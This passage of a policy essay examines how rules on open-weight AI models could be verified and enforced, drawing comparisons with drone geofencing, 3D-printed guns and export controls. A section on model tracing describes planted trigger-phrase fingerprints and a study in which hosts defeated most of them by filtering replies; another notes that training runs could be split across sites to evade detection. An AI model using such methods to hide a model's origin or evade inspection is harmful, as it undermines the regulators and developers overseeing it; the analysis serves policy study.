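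In July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) waived some of its rules so that state and local police could use approved counter-drone systems, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). More police forces will soon have this equipment, which will help to protect more stadiums and prisons but won't let anyone monitor the whole sky.

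### DJI's flight limits

For more than a decade, software did part of this work without inspectors. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market in small drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). Geofencing prevented violations instead of detecting them, and the government learned nothing about the pilot. It worked on careless owners of DJI drones, who were probably most of the people at risk of straying near an airport.

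DJI replaced the hard limits in its geofencing with warnings in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024 and in the remaining EU countries by January 2025, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. It made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025, and crossing a line on the map has since only triggered an alert, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. DJI (2025) said that the change fitted the FAA's aims for Remote ID. A few days later, it told critics that it had always meant geofencing as a voluntary way to educate pilots, not as enforcement.

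The argument would have been stronger if most drones had had Remote ID when DJI removed its geofencing in the US. The lightest models lost their geofencing too, and their users can switch Remote ID off, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Days before the removal, one of these light drones damaged the wing of a plane that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, so the removal cannot have caused the collision. The FBI had no Remote ID signal, but it found the pilot by other means, and he pleaded guilty.

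The FAA had never required DJI's flight limits, so DJI was able to remove them with a software update. ASSURE warned that this could lead to more flights into controlled airspace. It is hard to tell how much difference the change made, because the FAA still says only that it gets more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, and that figure is too rough to show an effect.

American regulators also have trouble tracing where a drone came from. The FCC keeps a list of equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. In July 2026 it proposed fining ten firms $25,000 each for ignoring its questions about sales of banned drones and surveillance equipment (sUAS News, *‘Shell game’ exposed*, 2026). Banned drones can go back on sale under unfamiliar brands, as can modified AI models.

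### Large training runs

As with nuclear material in Coe and Vaynman's example, the early stages of an open-weight model's life are much easier to watch than the later ones. Inspectors can easily verify a rule on release. They can verify a rule on large training runs if they have enough access to data centres, but they can do very little to verify a rule on private use.

Training is visible because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. The number of chips needed is:

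chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

The table assumes that each chip sustains 300 trillion operations a second for 90 days and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The figure for Kimi K3 is the rough estimate from the section on training costs, and Epoch AI estimated the other two.

| Model | Training operations | Chips for 90 days | Power |
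|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (open) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 2 megawatts |
| Kimi K3 (open) | About 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 6 megawatts |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 28,000 | 40 megawatts |

Outsiders can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis. The pictures showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the mayor had said only 15 were running. Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centres from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment and from building permits.

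A six-megawatt training run is much harder to spot. Many ordinary commercial data centres use more power than that, so a run like K3's could take place in part of one, and a satellite picture would show nothing unusual. Even at a large site, pictures show how much computing might be going on but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Catching up with the frontier takes much less computation than advancing it, so the runs that produce open-weight models are also harder to detect than frontier runs.

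Legal thresholds have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and California's frontier AI law applies to models above 10²⁶. K3's original training was near the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Further training of an existing model, as with GLM-5.3, may stay well below both.

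Records are more useful than pictures for training runs of this size. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and whether they are linked. Thousands of linked chips running nonstop for weeks suggest a training run rather than routine work such as hosting a website. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but it had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later. Sales records and customs data can also show who has chips, unless they were smuggled.

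The case of K3 casts doubt on these methods. Six days after Moonshot announced the finished model, the White House accused the company of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If the accusation is right, American officials either learned of the training too late to stop it or had no means of stopping it. They had the advantage of Moonshot's announcement, whereas inspectors of secret training usually don't know that a model exists.

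Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a stricter method in 2023. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the training it had declared could have produced those records. Shavit designed the scheme to keep the developer's model and data confidential. If a share *p* of a country's chips is taking part in a forbidden run and inspectors check *n* chips, then:

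chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a run used 4,300 of a million chips, inspectors who checked 1,000 of the million at random would have about a 99 percent chance of detecting it. The method therefore needs few inspections, but it works only if the government knows where all the chips are and the chips keep trustworthy records. Chips on sale today do not keep such records.

Developers could also evade inspection by splitting a training run among many small sites, but so far this is expensive for the strongest models. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. K3 uses about ten times as many weights at once, and slow connections between sites make large runs inefficient.

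### Release

A developer who publishes weights wants people to find them. Anyone could see that K3 was on Hugging Face on 27 July, so a government that required approval before release would know of a violation within hours. False alarms are very unlikely, and inspectors need no access to the developer's premises.

Once an open-weight model is released, inspectors can examine it without the developer's help, as CAISI, AISI and Irregular did with K3. In this respect it is easier to verify than a closed model, which inspectors can test as thoroughly only if the company switches off its filters or gives them direct access. But inspectors cannot learn everything from the weights. To find out whether the developer filtered its training data, they would have to infer it from the model's answers or ask to see the data.

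Leaks are the main exception, because outsiders can see that a file has appeared but not who posted it. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong model called "miqu" online. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A rule that punished unauthorised release would have applied to that employee, whom only Mistral and its customer could identify.

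A developer can publish a model in an afternoon, so λ in Coe and Vaynman's formula is close to 1. Inspectors will catch nearly every unlawful release, but only after people have downloaded the files, when it is too late to undo the release. Enforcement therefore depends on the threat of punishment, which works best on companies with property and staff in the country that made the rule.

### Private copies and private use

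Hugging Face counts downloads but cannot tell what people do with the files, or how many copies they pass to others. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models the way a company monitors its own service, and that researchers struggle even to measure how widely people use them.

Running a model leaves few traces. A laptop running a small model uses no more electricity than one running a game. An eight-chip server that can hold K3 draws roughly 14 kilowatts, a little more than a fast home charger for an electric car, so a business could run one without attracting attention.

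Finding such machines would take intrusive methods. In 1992 American federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and found heat from the lamps of an indoor cannabis farm. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001, in *Kyllo v. United States*, that this was a search and generally required a warrant. Even with a warrant, the camera would reveal a warm computer but not what was on it. Police would have to seize and examine the machine, and doing this often enough to deter people would require searching a great many innocent homes and offices.

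A government could instead require every computer to run software that looks for forbidden files, similar to the message scanning that the EU has struggled to agree on. This might catch people who kept an exact copy of a known model. But rounding the weights changes the file, so a simple comparison would miss the smaller versions of K3 that other users posted within days.

In practice, investigators notice the harm first and then trace it to its source. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators who trace these images to a suspect can build a criminal case even if nobody monitored the model.

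Tracing an attack back to the model used can be difficult. OpenAI could trace the July intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models because it had been running them itself. If someone had carried out the attack by running GLM-5.2 on a private server, no company would have had records to check.

Inspection therefore does little to enforce rules on possession or private use that need high compliance to work. A law against using an open model for fraud can still work as other fraud laws do, because victims complain and payments can be traced. But if someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, authorities may not find out until there is an outbreak.

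### Tracing the ancestry of a modified model

People who modify an open-weight model often publish the result under a new name. A regulator may want to know which model it came from, for example to hold the original developer liable or to find copies of a banned model. Developers also have commercial reasons to trace modified models. Moonshot's licence, for example, requires large products to display the name "Kimi K3".

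Investigators can best tell whether two models are related when they have both sets of weights. Training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so related models share patterns that unrelated ones would almost never share by chance. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford tested this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. Their method identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. A second version of the test could recognise a model made by cutting parts out of another.

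A model's behaviour sometimes provides accidental evidence of which model it was derived from. In 2024 three developers in the United States released Llama3-V, which Chinese researchers recognised as a copy of their own model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models could read rare ancient characters from a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua University, and they made the same mistakes. The Chinese team had scanned the strips themselves and never published the data. Two of the developers apologised and took the model down.

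A developer can also deliberately mark a model so that it can be identified later. Jiashu Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to give a specific, odd reply to a secret phrase, and that this behavior survives ordinary fine-tuning. An investigator can test a suspect service by typing the phrase, without seeing any weights. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked "miqu" file carried a watermark, which presumably helped the company trace it.

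These planted fingerprints are unreliable against a host who wants to hide where a model came from. In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues tested ten such schemes and completely defeated nine while keeping the model useful. The host could, for instance, filter out odd replies before they reached the investigator.

Investigators can sometimes identify the model behind an honest company's service from its answers alone. In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues compared the output of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models with the output of the published weights. Eleven did not match, perhaps because the companies had rounded or altered the weights to save money. Outsiders can therefore check a host's description of its product, but a mismatch is weak evidence of a violation.

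Distillation is harder to trace than any of these because the new model has its own weights, so comparing files doesn't help. Similar answers are ambiguous evidence too, because models increasingly learn from online text written by other models. This is one reason no public test has settled the dispute over whether Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable.

False alarms would become a serious problem if a regulator tried to check every model. On Hugging Face alone, a test that wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false matches, so each match would need further investigation. Casper and colleagues list model tracing as an open technical problem in the field. They also point out that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm even when a model's ancestry is clear.

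### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Rules on use should be easier to verify for closed models, whose makers see every request. The American government tested this in June 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use them. The stated reason was a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards against hacking, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

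Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company can estimate a user's country from an internet address with good accuracy, but a French student in Boston has an American address. Only identity documents would have established nationality. Anthropic's response stopped every foreign user but also wrongly cut off every American one. CompuServe had made a similar choice over German pornography law in 1995.

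The directive relied on the government's power to license exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Under American export rules, the bureau can tell a single company by letter that a particular item needs a licence. The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export rule could apply to somebody in Boston. Citizens, permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

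It is doubtful whether this power extends to a hosted model, because customers receive only answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company supplying computing power over the internet was providing a service, not exporting anything to the user. The government could argue that users receive controlled technology when a model writes working attack code for them, whoever holds the weights. That would at most justify restricting some of the answers, but the directive applied to all of them.

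The shutdown ended without a ruling on this point, because the Commerce Department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the episode did lasting damage to trust in American AI. They say it was no coincidence that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and advertised it as a model that any company could run regardless of borders. Zhipu must have trained the model before the directive, so the directive could have influenced only the release date and the marketing. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users on OpenRouter since late 2024. But foreign customers did learn that a decision in Washington could cut them off overnight.

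Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a ban on foreigners would keep most engineers at American AI companies from using their own products, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. They overstate the effect, because many of those employees are now citizens or permanent residents.

Anthropic could have obeyed the directive without cutting off Americans if it had already held a copy of every customer's passport. Its customers would then have faced Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, giving up their privacy so that the government could verify the company's compliance. Even that loss of privacy would not make verification possible for GLM-5.2. Zhipu has no list of the people who downloaded the model, and a complete list of downloaders would still leave out everyone who got a copy from somebody else.

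## Enforcement points: the case of 3D-printed guns

A government that cannot watch a technology's users may still be able to give orders to a company they depend on. An enforcement point, the last of the four criteria, is a person or firm that the technology must pass through and that a government can find, instruct and punish. A company that users can easily do without is not an enforcement point, even if it obeys the government, and neither is an indispensable supplier in a country that ignores the government's demands. The gatekeepers in Goldsmith and Wu's account of the internet, such as credit card firms and internet providers, were enforcement points.

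Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers but could have prevented the wrong, such as the accountant of a dishonest company. He thought that this was likely to work under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers themselves would deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
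- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for a technology that spreads cheaply, because one uncooperative supplier can serve everybody.

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually of melted plastic, by following a digital file. Someone who prints a gun depends on others to host the file and to sell the printer, the metal parts and the ammunition. American governments have tried to act at most of these points, with very different results.

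### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol. His group, Defense Distributed, had printed almost all of it in plastic on a second-hand industrial printer that cost about $8,000. The design used a nail as the firing pin and included a block of steel whose only purpose was to make the gun detectable, because federal law bans guns that metal detectors can't detect.

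People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then wrote to Wilson that he might have exported weapons data without a licence, and told him to take the files down while it decided. It had earlier applied the same theory to encryption software. Wilson took the files down immediately, but other people had already copied them to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that routinely ignores such demands.

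Wilson sued in 2015, arguing, as Bernstein had, that the files were speech. The following year a federal appeals court in New Orleans voted two to one not to suspend the rule while the case went on. The majority reasoned that Wilson could publish later if he won, but nobody could take the files back if he published now and lost. This was a good reason to hold back designs that were still private, but a weak one for the Liberator, which had been on file-sharing sites for three years.

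In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case, agreeing to let Wilson publish from 1 August and paying nearly $40,000 of his legal costs. A group of states sued, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the arrangement on 31 July, a few days after Wilson had put the files back online. Lasnik's order covered only the internet, so Wilson began selling copies to American customers by mail. In 2019 Lasnik struck down the permission because the State Department had not properly explained its reversal. The government moved the files under the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post a printer-ready gun file on the open internet, and another appeals court let that change go ahead in 2021.

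Throughout the eight years, anyone who wanted the Liberator files could get them. The government could find Wilson, give him orders and punish him, but people no longer needed him to get the files.

Well-known websites are still worth regulating because casual users rely on them. In 2025 Thingiverse, a large site for sharing printer designs, agreed to screen uploads for gun parts after the Manhattan district attorney pressed it to. States have also made it riskier to share files. California lets people sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code, with exceptions. In May 2026 New York banned the distribution of gun design files, and possession of them by unlicensed people who intend to make guns, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). These laws may deter residents who post under their own names, but they won't reach anonymous posters abroad.

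### Printer makers

New York also became the first state to regulate the printers. On 27 May 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that will forbid anyone to sell or deliver a printer in the state unless it blocks attempts to make guns and certain gun parts. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) also covers machines that cut parts out of solid material. It authorises a state library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop the blocking software.

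The ban would start in 2029 if everyone uses the full time allowed, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. Officials have 90 days to convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state has nine months after that to issue them, and the ban starts a year later. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue any standards until they find that it is.

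California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The June version would have barred the sale of any printer whose maker had not attested that it had blocking technology (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). The legislature then weakened it. The final version depends on ASTM International, a private standards body (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). If ASTM publishes an industry standard for blocking, the state has two years to turn it into rules. If ASTM has published none by 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking for one. The final version also drops an earlier provision that made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns.

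A bill in Washington State proposed up to five years in prison for sellers of unblocked printers, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*, but it had not become law by the time New York acted. Washington did pass a law on printed or unserialised guns this year, as did Colorado, Maine, New Jersey and Virginia, and a Minnesota bill failed, News From The States reports.

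Blocking is difficult partly because a printer normally receives only a long list of nozzle movements, which a program called a slicer generates from the shape in a design file. Either the printer would have to work out from the movements what it was making, or something else would have to screen the design first. Supporters say software can already match designs by shape. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) quotes a manager at Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, as saying that geometric search is "ready to be applied to this problem". The Spanish company Print&Go has offered a voluntary version of such blocking since 2024, and its founder sees a need for it in schools, where a few teachers supervise many students.

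Critics reply that a part's shape does not reveal its purpose. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) asks how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a replica from a weapon. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook that looks like a part for turning a semi-automatic rifle into a machine gun. Checking designs online would also expose people's private work, and Mir's *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) describes the New York rule as surveillance and censorship. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the two states' legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

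Decker is probably right about determined gun makers. Many hobby printers run open-source software that owners can replace, and he estimates that more than 3 million printers are already in use worldwide. But the law might stop some teenagers from printing a gun part on a family printer. Printer makers therefore fail Kraakman's third condition for skilled users and may meet it for careless ones. Without knowing how many people are in each group, nobody can yet say how much crime the law would prevent.

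### Kit sellers and the 2022 rule

Until recently most untraceable guns, or "ghost guns", came from kits. American law requires gun dealers to have a licence, sell guns with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. It treats the frame, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as the gun. Kits contained a frame that was about 80 percent finished, so sellers claimed they were selling only parts. Many buyers could finish the job in under half an hour, according to The Trace (2024), a newsroom that covers gun violence. One company, Polymer80, made more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021.

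The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) closed this gap with a rule that took effect in August 2022. It classed kits as firearms if buyers could readily turn them into working guns, so sellers needed licences and had to put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers. Hobbyists who passed a check could still buy them.

Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, and on 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion described a Polymer80 kit that a first-time user had assembled in 21 minutes with common tools. The court held only that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits. It left open challenges over particular products, according to Howe's *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*. Kits that need special tools or expertise to assemble may fall outside the rule, according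 to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

The best national figures are in ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, which counts the untraceable weapons that police recovered and reported. The total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously, because the law treats them as machine guns. The last column excludes them.

| Year | All untraceable weapons | Conversion devices | Without conversion devices |
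|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not given | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | not given | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

In 2023, the first full year of the rule, the total rose by less than 1 percent, after rising by 41 percent the year before. Excluding conversion devices, it fell by 11 percent. Untraceable weapons still made up 5.3 percent of the guns police asked ATF to trace that year, up from 0.5 percent in 2017. ATF thinks the rise over the whole period reflects both more weapons and police learning to recognise them, and that many recoveries are missing from its records.

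Local figures mostly fell too. Police in Baltimore recovered more than 500 ghost guns in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to ABC News (2025). Recoveries in California were 37 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

The rule probably caused part of this decline. Police recovered 43 percent fewer Polymer80 guns in 2024 than in 2022, according to the gun control group Everytown, and the company shut down. Recoveries of ordinary guns in California have stayed fairly stable since 2019, so the fall there is not simply due to police finding fewer guns overall.

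How much the federal rule contributed to the decline is not known. Cities and states were suing Polymer80 at the same time, and Everytown credits the litigation along with the regulation. Many states also passed laws. Maryland, which includes Baltimore, restricted sales of unserialised guns from June 2022 and possession from March 2023. California's count began falling in 2022, when the federal rule was in force for only the last four months. Kits sold before the rule also remain in circulation, which would hide some of its effect.

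The figures are even weaker evidence of whether the rule saved lives. Murders fell across the country in 2023 and 2024, including those with ordinary guns. Some people who could no longer buy a kit presumably bought a stolen or smuggled gun instead, and 42 percent of the guns that California traced in 2025 came from dealers in other states.

Enforcement was also incomplete. When The Trace (2025) checked 12 online retailers known for kits, at least four were still selling them. Defense Distributed moved its business to a desktop machine that cuts finished frames from solid metal. The rule on kits does not stop people from using this machine.

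### How many untraceable guns are printed

No national figure exists for the share of untraceable guns that are 3D-printed, because ATF's published counts do not separate them. ATF improved its system for recording printed guns in August 2024. In 20 cities for which Everytown found five years of data, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to a public radio report from WUFT (2025). That number is still small; New York City alone recovered 400 ghost guns of all kinds in 2023.

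The Trace also describes a study by researchers in Switzerland and Canada of more than 180 reports of crimes involving printed guns worldwide. Somebody fired a printed gun in only eight of them. The study's lead author, Stefan Schaufelbühl, expects criminals to use printed guns more, because in many places printing a gun may now be easier and cheaper than buying one. The best-known American case is the killing of Brian Thompson, head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan in December 2024. Police say the killer probably used a printed gun.

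Printed guns became more common as kits declined, so some would-be kit buyers may have switched to printing. The rule can't fully explain the increase, since it took effect halfway through the period. Printers also became much cheaper, with some now selling for $200, and designs improved.

### Metal parts and ammunition

Most practical printed guns are only partly plastic. Makers print the frame and add a metal barrel and slide. According to the campaign site Smoking Gun, established gun companies manufacture these metal parts and shops sell them online. US federal law lets people buy them without a background check, while European Union law treats them as essential components and controls them much like whole guns.

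European law controls gun parts such as barrels. This gives European governments an enforcement point that the American government has chosen not to use, but people can get around it. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark published plans for a gun intended to need no parts that the law controls. Its builder has to make the barrel at home, which takes more time and skill than printing, so many people who would print a gun won't make this one.

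Ammunition is harder still to make at home, and a gun is useless without it. Federal law prohibits convicted felons from possessing ammunition but does not require sellers to check buyers. California began checking them in 2019, and gun owners sued to stop the checks. Such checks affect the owners of some 400 million ordinary guns, so they provoke far more political opposition than a rule aimed at printed ones.

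### Possession in the United States and Japan

Federal law generally lets Americans make a gun at home for their own use. Everytown told Lieb that 11 states prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them. Police cannot search every home, so they usually find illegal guns when the owner does something else that attracts attention. In 2021 ATF and local police in Wisconsin investigated a convicted felon who was trading homemade guns for methamphetamine. They found several printers in his basement, along with a plastic pistol that did not set off an airport metal detector. He went to prison for 46 months.

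Japan bans private gun ownership with narrow exceptions and strictly controls ammunition. In 2014 police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, who had printed guns at home and shown them in an online video. They found no ammunition. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Japan had ten shootings and one death in 2021, according to national police figures, while about 21,000 people died in gun homicides in the United States.

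Japan's controls on guns and ammunition are not enough to prevent every assassination. In July 2022 a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe using a gun he had built from metal pipes, without a printer, and gunpowder he had made himself. The controls have kept shootings rare, though Japan also had few guns and little demand for them long before anyone could print one.

People in Japan could download the same files and buy the same printers as Americans, yet Japan still has very few shootings. Neither country's government could recall the files once people had copied them, but governments still had some control over the kits, metal parts and ammunition that people needed to make a working gun, and over anyone who kept such a gun.

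## Who could be made to enforce rules on open-weight models

An open-weight model needs chips to run, just as a printed gun needs ammunition to fire, so a government could try to give orders to chipmakers. It could also try to give orders to the developer that publishes the weights, the hub that usually stores them, the company that often hosts the model, or the companies and individuals who use it.

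### Chip suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and AMD, Google and Huawei design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the strongest chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes this as one of two shocks to Chinese developers that autumn, along with the launch of ChatGPT a month later. Open-weight models soon became central to Chinese developers' attempts to catch up.

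Opinions differ on how well the chip controls have worked. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of security law, calls them "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, and Moonshot's complaint that it lacks computing power suggests that they have hindered it.

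Chip shortages may also have encouraged companies to release weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own computers.

Training one strong open model takes few chips. A run the size of Kimi K3's needs roughly 4,300 for 90 days. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If better enforcement had stopped 95 percent of those 140,000, 7,000 would still have arrived. One company would not have got them all, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and the White House's accusation against Moonshot concerns servers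 in Thailand.

Chip controls can therefore limit how many strong models China produces and how soon, but they do much less to prevent any particular model and nothing about weights that are already public. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, goes further and questions whether the usual assumptions about where the chokepoints are still help policymakers.

### China's developers and Announcement No. 48

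A few dozen companies can train a strong open-weight model, and most of the leading ones answer to the Chinese government. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop them from doing so, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

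In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping publicly endorsed open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The list of technologies that need permission is much longer than the list of banned ones, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. On 16 October the commerce ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI (商务部 2026, Announcement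 No. 48). The public could comment until 15 November.

One part took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue comes into force, a company must register on the ministry's website before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it abroad, for instance by selling a patent;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party.

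The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company has to name the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also count.

Under China's export rules, offering a model as an online service does not count as exporting it. A ministry spokesman told 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API receives only answers, so no restricted technology has left. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get a licence automatically. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek, so the rules change little for them. By contrast, the American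 directive to Anthropic in June treated access to a hosted model as an export.

The announcement itself contains no size limits. These are in its first annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes in Chinese. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when the company exports it.

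*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the same figures. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) and some other accounts give "more than" 2 trillion, which makes no practical difference. The summary in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新, 2026) mentions only the number of weights, which makes the rule look narrower than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten.

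K3 shows why there are three tests. Its training probably took about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, but at 2.8 trillion weights it is well over the size limit. The ranking test covers strong models that are small and take little compute to train, but it is the vaguest test. A model may be ninth on one list and twelfth on another, and its rank can change between the day a company applies and the day it publishes the model.

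Other entries apply whatever the model's size. A model trained on what the government classes as "core data" could not leave China at all, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence. The ministry also proposes to ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Officials could read these two entries narrowly, as covering specialised hacking tools, or broadly, as covering any strong coding model, because the same abilities serve both coding and hacking. GLM-5.3, despite its hacking ability, was available for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the proposal evidently did not prevent its release.

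The ministry treats technology already made public through open source or academic papers as outside the rules, so they don't apply to K3. A company that wants to publish a new restricted model would need a licence, which it would receive automatically and almost as soon as it applied.

On 22 October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, announced in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, all within six days at most. Registering only gives the ministry information, though some English-language reports called it approval. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October, according to Token Runner. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the evidence for its registration is the post itself.

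In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. "Potential" seems right, because a company that gets its licence the same day it files a form is as free to publish as before. But the ministry would know about each release in advance, and it could stop issuing licences automatically without a new law. According to a post by 玉渊谭天, officials began drafting the rules in the first half of the year and consulted the leading companies, which suggests they planned the rules and weren't reacting to K3.

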